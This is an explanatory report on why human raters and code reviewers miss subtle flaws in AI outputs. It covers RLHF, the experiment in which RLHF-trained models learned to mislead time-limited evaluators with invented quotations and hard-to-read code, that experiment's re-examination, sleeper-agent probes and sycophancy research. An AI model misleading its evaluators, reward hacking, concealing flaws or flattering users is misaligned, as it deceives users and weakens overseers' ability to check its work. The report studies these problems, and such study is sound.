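# Why human evaluators miss subtle flaws in AI answers and code

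## What counts as missing a flaw, and why do human ratings matter?

People judge the answers, summaries and code written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at two points. During training, developers pay raters to judge a model's outputs, then train the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Later, reviewers read an answer or check a piece of code before deciding whether to use it. In this report, "evaluator" means either a rater or a reviewer. Both jobs depend on being able to tell good work from work that only looks good. If a reviewer misses a flaw, one faulty output gets through, but a rater who keeps missing the same kind of flaw helps teach a model to produce it.

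Review before use is most formal in programming. A developer, or a coding agent (an AI system that plans and writes changes largely on its own), submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared body of code, and someone should read it before it is added. It is hard to establish how often a person reads the agent-written ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub had no recorded review, and that AI agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest. But in repositories that also had human-written pull requests, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of people's had no recorded review, so the 61% probably reflects the kind of project as much as the kind of author. Someone may also have read a pull request without leaving a record.

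In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written code. This suggests that human review of agents' code has become normal, though it is often not independent. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

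### How ratings become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set out the procedure for summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to a much wider range of requests and turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained the model to imitate answers that people had written. Then came the part that depends on ratings:

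1. Collect ratings. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same request. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine outputs give 36 judgements of the form "this one is better than that one".
2. Train a reward model. This is a second model, which takes a request and an output and returns a single number, $r$. Training adjusts the numbers so that the probability of a rater preferring output A to output B comes out as $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores mean even odds; a gap of one point means the rater should pick A about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points about 88%.
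3. Optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty grows as the model drifts away from its starting point, because unlimited optimisation tends to find outputs that score well and are bad.

No person rates anything in step 3. Correctness affects the process only if raters noticed it in step 1 and cared about it. When their criteria conflicted during training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first. They asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

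Human ratings are also noisy. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Its reward models correctly predicted the preferences of the raters who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites average agreement of only about 63% between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their crowd workers. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, which preference ratings are meant to capture. But if one output is right and the other wrong, two raters who disagree can't both have picked the right one. Even raters who all agree may be choosing between two wrong answers. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer is often just better than the alternatives shown.

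RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem, replaces the reward model. AI systems also supply some of the preference ratings, and the balance between human and AI ratings in the newest models is not public. So human ratings matter most for tasks that have no automatic check, which are also the tasks where it is hardest to find out whether the raters were right.

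### Correctness, approval and the training score

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that people conflate in everyday talk about "good outputs."

Developers want outputs that are truly correct. Researchers approximate correctness with a *gold label*, the best available verdict on an output. For questions about long passages, Wen and colleagues used the answer that a group of three to five people settled on without a time limit. For programs, they required the code to pass every test, with an average of 34 tests per problem. Labeling every output this way would take too much work, and the labels can still be wrong because a program can pass every test and fail on a case that nobody tested. A reviewer who approves such a program has missed a flaw, but the approval is counted as correct in the study.

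Human approval is what a particular person accepts under ordinary conditions, which in this study meant three minutes for a question and ten for a program. It depends on the evaluator's *checking budget*: the time, expertise, information and tools available for one output. (Whether each budget has a detection threshold, a level of model ability beyond which evaluators miss more than a stated share of flaws, is a separate matter.)

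A reward model produces the training score because asking a person about every output in step 3 would cost too much. The model imitates human approval, so it also picks up human weaknesses.

*Reward hacking* means raising the training score without improving what the score was supposed to measure. People can often spot it easily. Wen and colleagues give the example of a summarising model that learned to do well on ROUGE, an automatic score, by writing barely readable summaries. Reward hacking is harder to spot when the reward model has learned a weakness that evaluators share. If confident rhetoric misleads raters, a reward model trained on their choices will also give it higher scores, and a language model that learns such rhetoric will gain on both the training score and human approval. A developer watching those two numbers would see steady progress, and only the gold labels would show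 that correctness had not changed.

### Error rates, with an example

Four measures describe how well evaluators do:

- The *approval rate* is the share of all outputs that evaluators judge correct.
- The *evaluation error rate* is the share of all outputs on which the evaluator's verdict differs from the gold label. It counts wrong outputs approved and correct outputs rejected.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judge correct. This is the measure of missed flaws.
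- The share of approved outputs that are wrong has no standard name in this work, but it is what matters to someone who uses whatever passes review.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 40 of them correct, and an evaluator approves 90% of the correct ones. The evaluator's false positive rate then rises from 30% to 48%, while the programs get no better. These false positive rates are close to those Wen and colleagues measured on programming tasks before and after RLHF, but the other figures are invented.

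| | False positive rate 30% | False positive rate 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs approved, of 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Wrong programs approved, of 60 | 18 | about 29 |
| Approval rate | 54% | about 65% |
| Evaluation error rate | 22% | about 33% |
| Share of approved programs that are wrong | 33% | 44% |

Approval rises by about 11 points, and the entire increase comes from approving wrong programs. Someone who sees only the approval rate cannot detect this, because approval would also have risen to 65% if the false positive rate had stayed at 30% and the model had improved from 40 correct programs to 58.

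The false positive rate also differs from the chance that an approved output is wrong, which depends heavily on how good the model is. If the same evaluator, with the worse rate of 48%, reviews 100 programs from a model that gets 90 right, about 86 pass, and fewer than five of those, or 5.6%, are wrong. So a high false positive rate doesn't necessarily mean that most approved work is bad, and a stronger model can make review look safer even if the evaluator has become no better at spotting flaws, or somewhat worse.

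Studies also have to turn a person's opinion into a yes or a no. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators for their confidence in steps of 25 points and counted anything above 50% as approval, so an evaluator who could not decide counted as rejecting the output. In RLHF itself, raters usually compare outputs rather than judge whether each one is correct, so missing a flaw means ranking the flawed output above a sound one.

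### Where a flaw comes from

None of these rates depends on how a flaw arose, but the remedy does. Suppose a program handles short lists properly and fails on long ones. The model may have been unable to write a better one, which makes the flaw an ordinary mistake. Or earlier training may have rewarded programs that passed the two or three small tests a rater had time to try, so the model learned to write code that passes small tests. Or the model may have had the information that the program fails on long lists and written it so that the reviewer would not find out, which is deliberate concealment. The code could be identical in all three cases, and a reviewer who sees only the code may be unable to tell them apart.

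Other evidence can narrow down the cause of a flaw. A habit learned in training should show up when many outputs from before and after training are compared. If the model points out the flaw when asked about it separately, inability is a less likely explanation, though the question itself may have helped the model find it.

Researchers classify AI errors differently. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind distinguish mistakes, where the AI system did not know that its output would cause harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against the developer's intent. Their example of misalignment is an AI system giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny although the system knows they are wrong. They use "know" very broadly, including biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct, so a habit of winning approval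 can count as misalignment, as a deliberate lie would. They also say that their categories overlap.

Wen and colleagues classify misleading behaviour by whether the developers intended it. In *unintended sophistry* ("U-Sophistry"), a model becomes better at convincing evaluators of wrong answers without its developers wanting it to. The intended kind appears in experiments where researchers induce misleading behaviour, for instance by training a model to write vulnerable code whenever a certain trigger is present. Because "unintended" refers to the developers, the term applies whether the model is hiding something or has only learned a habit.

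### Inserted bugs and natural flaws

To measure how many flaws evaluators miss, researchers need to know which outputs have flaws. They can plant flaws (*inserted bugs*) or collect mistakes a model made on its own (*natural flaws*). McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI did both in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

To insert bugs, contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as though they had caught it in review. They also tested each bug on a *critic*, a model that points out possible errors in another output, and were supposed to keep only bugs that the critic missed at least once in three attempts. In one example, the original function returns a list of *n* separate empty lists, while the altered version returns *n* references to a single list. The altered version's result looks correct when printed, but changing one of the inner lists changes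 them all.

The natural flaws came from programs that an earlier rater had scored low, noting a clear problem, so someone had already caught each flaw. McAleese and colleagues found the inserted bugs harder for people to spot and more severe on average, but less like the errors that models really make. The miss rate on either set is therefore an unreliable estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, and neither set includes natural flaws that nobody has noticed.

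Researchers still plant bugs for practical reasons. Many real answers contain no serious flaw, so reviewing them wastes expensive time. Contractors may also struggle to judge whether a critic's obscure complaint about unaltered code is valid, whereas with a known bug they only have to check whether the reviewer found it. Planting bugs also lets researchers control how visible each one is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent. On some tasks the agent delivered correct code, on others code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and on others code with a *silent defect*, which passes the checks and gives no outward sign that anything is wrong.

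A test also needs clean cases, since a checker that rejects everything would catch every planted flaw. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of automated checks on scientific code with 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. The checks stopped 64 of the defects. When several AI models were compared as reviewers, those that detected the most defects also rejected the most clean changes, but most of their objections identified real weaknesses in the supposedly clean work.

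*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of AI judges, had the same problem. The judges flagged some answers that did not contain the planted error, which looked like false alarms. When people reviewed 25 of these, 22 turned out to contain a different, real error, two had the wrong label, one was unclear, and none was a confirmed false alarm. An output can contain errors besides the one researchers planted, so an evaluator who flags one of those can be wrongly recorded as mistaken.

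## Did RLHF teach models to mislead raters in the main experiment?

The best-known evidence that RLHF makes wrong outputs harder to catch comes from an experiment that Wen and colleagues published in September 2024 and presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. They asked people to judge the outputs of two small language models before and after RLHF. After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but the evaluators approved more outputs overall and many more of the wrong ones. About a year later, three other researchers examined the code and found that the training for the reading task had cut off most of the text that the questions were about. The recorded human judgements were real, but it is now much less certain that ordinary RLHF would have produced the same change.

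### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words. Of the four answer options for each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it, so guessing would be right about half the time. The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithm problems, and the model had to write a Python program for each.

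Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Llama 2, from Meta, learned the reading task from 531 example answers with arguments. DeepSeek-Coder, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned the programming task from 2,148 problems with reference solutions. At this point each was an *initial model*. Wen and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, to get an *RLHF model*. They did this with three different rewards:

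- **Task-specific reward, for QuALITY.** A reward model learned to imitate people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments. Khan and colleagues had collected these verdicts for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a 2024 study in which the people judging had no time limit.
- **General reward, for QuALITY.** A reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, look at the outputs of two models and say which is better.
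- **Simple-test reward, for APPS.** Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the initial model could pass.

The rule, whether a program passed two easy tests, came from a pilot study in which evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. To see how well the rule stood in for a person, Wen and colleagues compared it with the verdicts that evaluators later gave. The correlation was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The evaluators' verdicts had a lower correlation, 0.49, with the gold label for whether the program was correct.

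### The evaluators and their checking budget

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept 35 of them after a trial round. For programming they hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience, and kept 10. They dropped people who agreed with whatever the model argued, submitted verdicts that seemed to come from ChatGPT, or wrote malformed tests. Those who remained were probably more careful than typical crowd workers.

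For a reading question, evaluators saw the passage, both answer options and the model's argument. Few people can read nearly 4,000 words in the three minutes allowed, so evaluators mostly had to search the passage for relevant parts. For a program, they had ten minutes and could run it on their own inputs. The interface blocked copying to stop them from pasting the code into ChatGPT. Evaluators did not know which model had written an output, and none of them saw the same question twice.

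Evaluators earned \$3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and \$1.50 for anything else. For programs, a correct verdict earned \$9 at full confidence and \$4 at 75% confidence, a wrong verdict earned \$1 at full confidence and \$2 at 75%, and "unsure" earned \$2. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and the scale did so because a guess at 75% confidence never paid less. But it also rewarded overconfidence. An evaluator who thought a verdict had a chance $p$ of being right could expect $9p + (1-p) = 1 + 8p$ dollars at full confidence and $4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p$ at 75%. Full confidence paid more on average whenever $p$ exceeded one sixth, so someone who only wanted the money would always claim to be certain. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. The yes-or-no verdicts are more reliable, because evaluators could always expect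 to earn more by choosing the verdict they thought likelier.

### Approval rose and accuracy did not

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each setup. The results were similar in all three. Changes are in percentage points.

| Setup | Approval rate | Correctness | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 | barely changed | 42.9% to 58.5% (+15.6) | 41.0% to 65.1% (+24.1) |
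| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 | −1.8 | 40.8% to 48.2% (+7.4) | 46.7% to 70.2% (+23.5) |
| APPS, simple-test reward | +14.3 | barely changed | 31.3% to 45.7% (+14.4) | 29.6% to 47.9% (+18.3) |

The last column matters most here. For it, Wen and colleagues sensibly counted only questions that both the initial model and the RLHF model got wrong. Otherwise the RLHF model might have looked more misleading just because its remaining mistakes were on harder questions. This restriction makes the sample smaller. In each setup, the two models were both right or both wrong on 200 of the 250 questions, in roughly equal numbers, so each false positive rate is based on about 100 outputs. If each output is one independent verdict, the standard error on the difference between two such rates is about 7 points. The increases of 18 to 24 points are much larger than that, but their exact size is uncertain.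 Even the initial Llama model's false positive rate varied between samples of questions, from 41.0% on one to 46.7% on the other.

In the task-specific row, error rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0. Approving more wrong outputs raises both figures equally, while rejecting more correct outputs raises error and lowers approval. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, the increase in rejected correct outputs is therefore half the gap, $(15.6 - 6.0)/2 = 4.8$ points, or nearly a third of the total increase in error. So this training left people worse at recognising right answers as well as wrong ones. In the other two setups, the extra errors came almost entirely from approving wrong outputs.

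Wen and colleagues checked two mundane explanations. A few gullible evaluators could have produced the averages, but the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual evaluators in the three setups, in the order of the table. Tests on the size of the individual increases gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The last is borderline, as one might expect with ten evaluators.

Evaluators put no less effort into judging the RLHF model's outputs than the initial model's, which rules out laziness as an explanation. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes for both models. On programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the RLHF model's work and 540 on the initial model's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the RLHF model's programs. But both averages are close to the 600-second limit, so the measured rates come from evaluators who were short of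 time. Wen and colleagues did not test how much another ten minutes would have helped.

### How the wrong outputs persuaded people

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' written reasons for their verdicts alongside the models' outputs. In the reading task, both models produced made-up evidence, but the initial model's was often irrelevant or made no sense. For example, both models wrongly answered a question about redirecting money in relation to open-access journals, concluding that publishers would end up with more funds. The initial model gave only a general argument. The RLHF model gave what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and billions of dollars in gains for the British and American economies. An evaluator agreed with it and cited the statistics as the reason, although national economic gains are weak evidence of publishers' income.

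At other times the RLHF model picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which misled even evaluators who went back to the text. Its arguments were also more consistent. The initial model sometimes began by defending option A and finished by defending option B, and evaluators noticed. The RLHF model usually stuck to one option, and its reasoning mistakes, often about cause and effect, were harder to see. This made consistency, normally a reasonable sign that someone knows the subject, an unreliable guide to whether the answer was correct.

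Wrong programs misled evaluators mainly by passing the tests the evaluators wrote themselves. The initial model's wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, while the RLHF model's could pass all three to five. One program passed four of an evaluator's tests, leaving the evaluator completely sure it was right, but passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict which tests people would write. A simpler possible explanation is that training rewarded programs that passed two easy tests, and programs that handle easy inputs tend to pass easy tests whoever writes them.

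The RLHF model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short named pieces that each do one job) and more branching. One problem was to determine whether a set of points could all lie on two parallel lines. The initial model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, and it was laid out clearly enough that an evaluator could see it was missing a condition without running it. The RLHF model's program passed only 32.6%, but its logic was so hard to follow that the evaluator gave up reading it and wrote three tests instead, all of which it passed.

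Evaluators also tended to look first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The RLHF model made fewer of these, which improved the code but removed a cue that evaluators had used to spot programs that were wrong in other ways.

### Training on correctness, and a probe that failed

If the reward passed raters' weaknesses on to the models, models trained on a reward without those weaknesses should mislead raters less. To test this, Wen and colleagues retrained the models, rewarding them only when an output was correct according to its gold label. People then judged the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the three original rewards.

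This comparison shows that the training code could improve a model when the reward tracked correctness. Evaluators also became better calibrated on programs, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The reading result is less informative. Nothing in this training rewarded good explanations, so the arguments were unconvincing and many evaluators chose "unsure". Because "unsure" counts as a rejection, unconvincing arguments would have held the false positive rate down even if evaluators had become no better at finding mistakes.

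Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) had built one for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears. They recorded a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to whether it was a helpful AI, took the difference, and measured how far the activations for later outputs leaned in that direction. On sleeper agents the probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues found that a similar probe did little better than guessing on their RLHF model, even after they replaced the simple difference with a small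 neural network and searched over its settings.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concludes that a method that catches deliberately built deception may miss the unintended kind. That seems right, but the probe's failure doesn't show whether the RLHF model "knew" that its outputs were wrong. A probe can detect the switch between two modes that a sleeper agent makes when it meets a trigger, but a model that has only picked up a persuasive style may have no such switch.

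### What the training code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, planned to extend the experiment by using feedback from an AI system instead of people. They first reran the reading task with the general reward and the original code. As in the original experiment, the training score went up and accuracy went slightly down. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

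The cause appears to be that the code kept only the opening of each passage. The model received 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage, although Llama 2 could take in 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the short version still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 86% to 89% of questions. This is one model's opinion, but GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full passage.

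The reward models had even less information. They scored each answer using the question, the two options and the argument, but no part of the passage. The training data for the task-specific reward model also left out the passage. So neither reward model could tell a real quotation from an invented one, or check whether an answer was true.

Together, these two omissions explain a good deal. In most cases the model could not work out the right answer, so it lost nothing by settling on one letter. If "A" and "B" are right about equally often, that strategy scores about 50%, and Chandna and colleagues report that accuracy in the original experiment went from about 52% to about 50%. Only the argument could then earn a higher reward, and the reward model could score it only on how it sounded. One would expect such training to produce invented statistics and a confident, consistent defence of a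 guess. Because the model had no chance to learn to be right in most cases, the experiment can't show whether it would have learned to persuade rather than to be accurate if both had been possible.

For most questions, this model had never received the relevant text, which also changes how its misleading arguments should be described. Someone who reads a made-up quotation may well assume that the writer knew the real text and distorted it. If we use a human word at all, "bluffing" is closer to what happened here than "lying".

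### The rerun, and what the ablation shows

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading task with the general reward and trained again. They made three changes:

1. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model.
2. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters and room for 128,000 tokens, since the full passages would not fit otherwise.
3. They had the model reason first and answer afterwards, where the original had asked for the answer first. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions, which now told it to distrust any quotation that did not match the passage word for word.

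This time accuracy rose along with the training score, from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer favoured one letter so heavily.

Because three things changed at once, it is hard to tell which one mattered. Chandna and colleagues therefore ran an *ablation*, a further run that removes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the newer model and the new prompts, but again gave the model shortened passages and the reward model no passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the gain.

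But Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as the training score going up while accuracy goes down, and by that definition it had already disappeared in this ablation run, even though the text was still missing. Changing the model or the prompts was therefore enough to remove it. In their summary, they nonetheless attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information. Their ablation supports only the weaker claim that the original decline was fragile, since it went away when the model and the prompts changed.

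Wen and colleagues argued that approval rose while correctness failed to improve, so their case never depended on the original fall in accuracy, which was only 1.8 points. Under the usual, broader definition, a model whose accuracy stays near 50% while its score climbs would still count as reward hacking. The repaired run does show that training on a general reward model can teach this task rather well when the text is available.

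### The programming task is less damaged

The code shortened the programming problems too, but less severely. It cut each description off at 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30% to 35% of the problems. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, and some reference solutions are longer than that. A model under this limit may learn to write dense code to fit, and dense code is harder to review. This could explain part of the loss of readability even if training put no pressure on the model to confuse evaluators.

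The objection about shortened problem descriptions in the programming task is weaker than the one about the reading task. About two thirds of the descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the program, so the model could improve its score by writing better code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of the programming result.

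In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two easy tests rather than using a model of human preferences. They disclosed this from the start, and chose weak tests because people test weakly. The experiment shows that a model trained this way produces wrong programs that get past people who rely on easy tests. This mechanism is believable, and any developer who rewards a model for passing a thin set of tests should worry about it. The experiment is weaker evidence about RLHF with a reward model learned from ratings, which may pick up other things that raters notice, such as clear structure.

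Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming training. They also did not rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward, although they expect the same problem there because that reward model was not given the passage either. Each of their runs needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget. Most importantly, they did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured how often people approve the repaired model's wrong answers.

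### The original authors' reply

The re-examination first appeared online on 1 December 2025. That version includes a reply in which Wen's side defends both the word "unintended" and the realism of the experiment.

Wen and his co-authors say that the flaws in the rewards were part of the design, meant to simulate flawed supervision. They call the work a "model organism" study, which produces a problem in a small, controlled system to examine it. They did not instruct the model to deceive anyone, train it on examples of deception or reward it for misleading people. In their view, a reward that a model can exploit does not make the exploitation intentional. They add that intention is a matter of degree and accept that others may draw the line elsewhere.

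They say the setup is realistic because shortened inputs are common in popular reinforcement learning software, and because many companies lack the computing power for long texts, even if OpenAI and Anthropic have it. They withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who have too little time to check a long source.

Wen and colleagues' description of the sophistry as unintended seems mostly fair in their sense of the word, since there is no sign that they designed the shortened passages to produce bluffing. Chandna and colleagues argue instead that the experiment belongs with studies that build misleading models on purpose.

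The reply on realism is harder to accept. The comparison with hurried raters has some merit, because visitors to Chatbot Arena often judge answers they can't check, and a reward model that learns from them will inherit this limitation. But a rater with three minutes and the passage can still look up a suspicious quotation, as the evaluators in this experiment could. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study, whom Wen's first author gave as the precedent, could not read the whole passage, but they had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were real, and in some conditions they heard an opposing argument. The reward model had neither aid. The comparison also doesn't justify the other omission, which was withholding the passage from the model that had to answer the question. A developer who found that most training questions were unanswerable would normally treat that as a bug and fix it.

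The 2024 paper also called its method a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasted it with earlier studies that had engineered bad behaviour. It did not mention the missing text, and readers accepted the description. For example, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis published before the re-examination, cites the reading result as an illusion of improvement "inherent in standard RLHF pipelines".

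### What survives

The measurements of human judgement are still valid, because the evaluators had the full passage in front of them and the faults in the training code did not affect what they could check. Under a three-minute limit, they approved 65% to 70% of the RLHF model's wrong answers on the questions that both models got wrong. Under a ten-minute limit, they approved 48% of its wrong programs. Before any reinforcement learning, people already approved 41% to 47% of the initial models' wrong answers and 30% of their wrong programs. These are high rates of missed flaws for screened and paid evaluators checking outputs from models that were weak at the task.

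The increase is also real for these particular models. Training made their wrong outputs more convincing to people who had played no part in the training and did not know which model they were judging. This supports the claim that if the reward is given without a way to check whether an answer is true, optimising for it can produce answers that fool people who could in principle have checked. Some real training will meet that condition, for instance when raters judge answers about sources they have not read.

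The claim that ordinary RLHF causes the increase is much weaker than it looked in 2024. In two of the three setups, the training lacked information a competent developer would have supplied, and the third used a hand-made reward. Chandna and colleagues say they don't doubt the general risk, and that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in deployed products. But they argue that we can learn little from this experiment about how large the effect is when developers train on ratings from hired raters and the pipeline works as it should.

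However, the rerun does not show that repaired training is harmless, because it measured accuracy but not how often evaluators approved correct or wrong answers. A model can become more accurate and also more persuasive when it is wrong. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, while the false positive rate rises from 47% to 70%, as in the original, and evaluators approve 80% of correct answers throughout. The share of approved answers that are wrong would then fall from 38% to 25%. Users would be better off on average, even though evaluators had become much worse at catching the remaining mistakes.

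As of December 2026, no published study seems to have settled this by showing the repaired models' outputs to timed human evaluators. A related experiment suggests a milder effect. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training a single adviser to be more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate, but apparently did not make it less accurate either. The judge was an AI model, so the result may not carry over to people. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) cites the re-examination. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Fluri has since argued more broadly, with Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, that studies of misaligned models routinely report one configuration without testing how much the result depends on small design choices. This criticism applies to the reading experiment and,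 on a smaller scale, to the rerun that called it into question.

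## What other evidence shows that ratings reward what convinces?

Wen and colleagues' experiment can't show what ordinary RLHF does, but other researchers have studied the steps of the suspected process separately: which features raters favour regardless of correctness, what reward models learn from those preferences, and what training then makes more common. They generally find that raters' preferences for such features are modest and vary between groups, but that reward models and training can strengthen them.

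### How training enlarges a preference

Suppose the reward for an output is $r = a\,c + b\,p$. Here $c$ is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The variable $p$ is 1 if the output is persuasive, meaning it has some quality that raters like whether or not the content is right, and 0 otherwise. The weights $a$ and $b$ depend on what raters noticed and preferred.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of RLHF with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In this version, training multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the output's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. They prove that a feature becomes more common exactly when outputs with it have a higher average multiplier than outputs without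 it.

The table applies this rule to one question that the model initially gets right half the time, with $\beta = 1$ and invented weights. In the first three rows, half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones start out persuasive.

| What the reward counts | Correct answers | Persuasive share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only ($a=1$, $b=0$) | 50% to 73% | stays at 50% |
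| Persuasiveness only ($a=0$, $b=1$) | stays at 50% | 50% to 73% |
| Both equally ($a=1$, $b=1$) | 50% to 73% | 50% to 73% |
| Persuasiveness only, when 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones start out persuasive | 50% to 36% | 80% to 92% |

When the reward depends on both correctness and persuasiveness, the model becomes more accurate and its remaining mistakes become more convincing. Wrong answers to the same question all have $c = 0$, so their rewards differ only because of persuasiveness, and any positive $b$ shifts the model towards the more persuasive ones. Increasing $a$ reduces the number of wrong answers but doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

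If the model never gets a question right, training can't improve correctness, even with perfect raters, because there is no correct answer to reinforce. Any $b$ above zero will still improve the presentation of its wrong answers.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to side with the user when it should correct them. To look for its source, Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied 15,000 of the answer comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these labels. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were held fixed. Matching the user's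 beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the mistake. The preference model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions and had no internet access, so their choices largely tested whether they could recognise the truth unaided.

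The test was also severe, because Sharma and colleagues had picked each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Selecting answers with the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects, though in one set of tests it reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

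More recent data suggest that raters prefer agreeable answers only slightly on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries.

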